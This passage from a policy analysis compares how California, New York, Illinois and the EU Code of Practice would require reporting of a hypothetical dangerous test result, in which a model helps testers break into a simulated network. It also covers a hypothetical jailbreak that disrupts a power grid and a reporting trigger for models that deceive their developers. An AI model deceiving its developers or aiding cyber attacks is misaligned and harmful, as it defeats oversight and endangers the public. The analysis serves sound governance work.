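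The Code also requires a developer to reconsider its safety case if a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model", including another company's, suggests that the developer's own risks are unacceptable. The developer judges similarity from the public and private information it has, and it cannot respond to a near miss it doesn't know about.

### A dangerous test result under all four regimes

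Suppose that in March 2027 company A, a large American developer that has signed the Code, tests a model it plans to release in May in the United States and the EU. Testers of modest skill can break into a simulated company network with the model's help but not without it. They repeat the test with company B's public model, which A uses as a proxy, and it helps almost as much. No one has attacked a real network.

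In California, this result is not a critical safety incident, because no harm has occurred. It may not be a catastrophic risk either, since the model helped people hack rather than acting alone. If A's model had broken in unaided, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in UK AISI's test, A might well have to treat the result as evidence of catastrophic risk. A would then have to include a summary in the report it publishes at release, with any redactions needed for public safety. The quarterly summaries would cover the result only if it affected A's assessment of the risk from using the model internally.

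The answer is the same under the New York and Illinois laws. New York's 72-hour deadline makes no difference because nothing triggers it. From 2028, however, an auditor under the Illinois law could examine whether A had assessed such a result as its framework requires.

If one of company A's safety employees thought the company was hiding a serious danger, the law in California and Illinois would protect that employee for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority, provided the danger was specific and substantial and resulted from a catastrophic risk. The protection doesn't cover telling company B.

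The EU Code covers the finding much more directly. It defines the risk of "cyber offence" as *enabling* large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making them much easier for people to carry out. Company A must estimate this risk and compare it with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, A must reduce it and assess the model again before continuing development or releasing the model. A must include the test results in the Model Report, so the AI Office should have them around the time of the release in May, about two months after the test. If A decides the model is too dangerous to release, it never has to send a Model Report.

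| | Duty on company A | Who would learn of the result | Would company B be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No incident report, and a published summary only if A treats the result as a catastrophic risk | Possibly the public, at release | No |
| New York | The same | The same | No |
| Illinois | The same, with audits from 2028 | The same, and possibly an auditor | No |
| EU | Reduce the risk if it is too high, and report the results | The AI Office, around the time of release | Only if the AI Office chose to tell it |

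The AI Office does have a way to tell company B. When developers identify the risks of their models, they must take into account any relevant information the Office has sent them. But the Code doesn't require the Office to send such information, and EU confidentiality rules limit what it can reveal about company A.

Company A also found that B's public model gives almost as much help, and B is even less likely to learn of this finding through these laws. The state laws require a developer to report only on its own models. Members of the public can also report to the states, but those reporting systems are for incidents, and A's finding came from a test. In the EU, A might mention B's model as a comparison in its Model Report, but then the AI Office would know about the problem and B might not. These laws don't stop A from telling B directly, for example under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement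 if both are members.

Suppose that after the release, a group jailbreaks Company A's model and uses it to help shut down part of a European power grid for a day. Nobody dies, and the damage is $300 million. Company A would probably have five days to report this to the AI Office as a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the disruption was irreversible. It would probably still not have to file an incident report with any of the three states.

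### Broad and narrow triggers

New York seems to have moved towards the Frontier Model Forum's view that near misses and early warning signs should mostly be shared voluntarily. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of the RAISE Act also required reporting of "unauthorized use of a frontier model" and critical failures of technical or administrative controls. The final law dropped both triggers, either of which could well have covered a serious jailbreak.

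A good argument for narrow reporting triggers is that developers constantly find new jailbreaks, most of them minor, and a state office with a few staff can't assess them all. The curl project's experience with AI-generated reports shows how quickly weak reports can use up reviewers' time.

The deadlines could also discourage companies from warning each other. If company B tells company A that someone used A's model in a disaster, A may have enough evidence to start the 72-hour reporting period in New York and Illinois, so some lawyers might prefer not to receive such warnings. Under the present definition of a reportable incident, a warning will rarely start that period, because the disaster has to be so large that A would probably hear about it anyway. Warnings would start it much more often if a single jailbreak had to be reported.

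But the narrow triggers don't fit the laws' stated purpose. The California Legislature wrote that timely reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, and New York's law includes a similar statement. Yet a developer can discover such a capability in a test without having to file an incident report in either state. The only trigger that requires no harm concerns models that deceive their developers, so legislators were evidently willing to ask for an early warning of deception but did not ask for one about misuse.

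A threshold based on severity would avoid most of the flood. Suppose that ten developers each make 1,000 safety findings a year, of which five are serious, and that an official needs half a day to read a report. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Trigger | Reports a year | Serious findings included | Working days to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every finding | 10,000 | 50 of 50 | 5,000 |
| Findings that developers grade as severe | 540 | 40 of 50 | 270 |
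| Only findings followed by a disaster | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

The middle row assumes that developers grade four of every five serious findings as severe, and wrongly grade one in twenty of the others as severe. One or two officials could read the resulting reports, whereas reading every finding would take more than twenty. The drawback is that officials would miss ten serious findings, and more if companies chose low grades to avoid reporting. Officials would therefore need to check a sample of the findings companies graded as minor.

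The EU instead has developers put most test results into one scheduled report per model. They can include data on near misses in a report on a related serious incident, so each near miss doesn't need its own notice. The Code also requires developers to run the tests, which makes it harder for them to avoid reporting a danger by not looking for it. Samwald and colleagues also try to reduce companies' fear of reporting by saying that a serious incident report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The three state laws have no equivalent statement, and in Illinois the reports go directly to the official who can sue the developer.

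The EU's regime is the best suited of the four to early warnings, but its main weakness is timing, because a report that arrives on release day gives officials no chance to warn hospitals or other developers beforehand. It would help more if developers sent a short confidential notice when a test result crossed a preset threshold, weeks or months before the full Model Report. New York could try something similar without a new law, because its office can consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency.

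Most of these duties also do not apply to the owners of weaker models. The state laws cover only models above the computing threshold, though California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller ones. The California Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass another law.

### Filings and enforcement so far

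It is too early to judge how well the laws work. New York's reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027, and so does Illinois's, according to Carahsoft, a company that supplies technology to governments. So neither state has any overdue incident reports to pursue yet.

California's reporting duty has applied for most of a year, but outsiders can't request the reports, and the first official summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. Until then it is hard to know whether any developer has filed a report. A total of zero could mean either that no incident met the definition or that a company failed to report one. A fine would be easier to notice, because the Attorney General has to go to court to collect it.

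The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since then it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Campos expected the AI Office to start gradually and concentrate on certain areas first. The Office's correspondence with developers is largely confidential, so it could persuade a company to fix a model without other developers learning what was wrong.
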